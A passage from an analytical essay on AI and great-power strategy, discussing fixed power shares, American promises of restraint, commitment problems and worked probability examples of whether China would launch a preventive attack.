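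The parties would also need to decide what happened if a review failed. If the old shares lapsed, the stronger side could refuse every offer and then use its strength. If the old shares continued, whoever benefited from them could block any change, as in Lebanon, where an outdated ratio survived because successive governments avoided a census. A mixed rule might work better, with the old shares continuing by default but moving a little after each failed review towards a target agreed at the start.

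That target could be fairer to poorer countries, but the steps towards it would have to be small. In an earlier example, a state would accept a cut of up to about 2.7 points in its chance of winning but would attack to avoid a larger one. If it knew more cuts would follow, it would count those too, so the first would have to be even smaller.

### Keeping the lead but promising restraint

An American government that rejected fixed shares could still try to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. They distinguish this from preserving a balance of AI capabilities, as a fixed-share rule would. They argue that governments should weigh restraint against other options, not that it is the best one. The United States could begin without agreeing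 on a baseline. There is some precedent for restraint in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes chose nuclear forces that favoured stability over the ability to win.

The commitment problem arises again here, because a state that dominated the world would have little to fear from breaking its promise. American intentions could also change with a new government or as domination became easier.

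Costly gestures do not necessarily prove that a state intends to show restraint. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 5 to a state that does intend to and 20 to one that plans to conquer its rivals later. The second state would match whatever the first spent, so its rivals could not tell them apart. Patell and Guest think deposits that a state would forfeit by breaking its word are more promising, although the gain from breaking it might exceed any deposit.

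The United States could instead try to make conquest impossible, for example by building AI systems that refused to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check that nobody had altered the systems, that no secret ones existed, and that the systems would not help build less restrained successors. Even an AI system used only for ordinary research could contribute to inventions with military uses. This approach would require at least as much inspection as a fixed-share rule.

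Restraint becomes easier if rivals are uncertain. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to conquer China. The combined risk of conquest is 15 per cent. If China would attack at any risk above 10 per cent, lowering the chance that the United States would use its advantage for conquest to 30 per cent would be enough to prevent an attack, because the combined risk would fall to 9 per cent. If China were certain that AI could give a decisive advantage and that the United States would get it first, that chance would have to fall to 10 per cent or less.

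Even a believable promise of restraint would guarantee only a rival's survival. The United States could keep that promise and still use its advantage to demand better terms on trade or Taiwan, which is the kind of peace the declining state fears in Fearon's model. In Forethought's example, if restraint guaranteed the loser 100 units instead of 1, each power would value an even-odds gamble as much as a certain 1,000 units, up from 100. That is still far below the 5,000 each would get from an even split.

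American policy is closer to restraint than to fixed shares, because restraint would let the United States keep its lead. But under the agreement the two presidents reached in Shenzhen, a human commander could still order an attack that AI had made possible, so the agreement is not restraint in Patell and Guest's sense.
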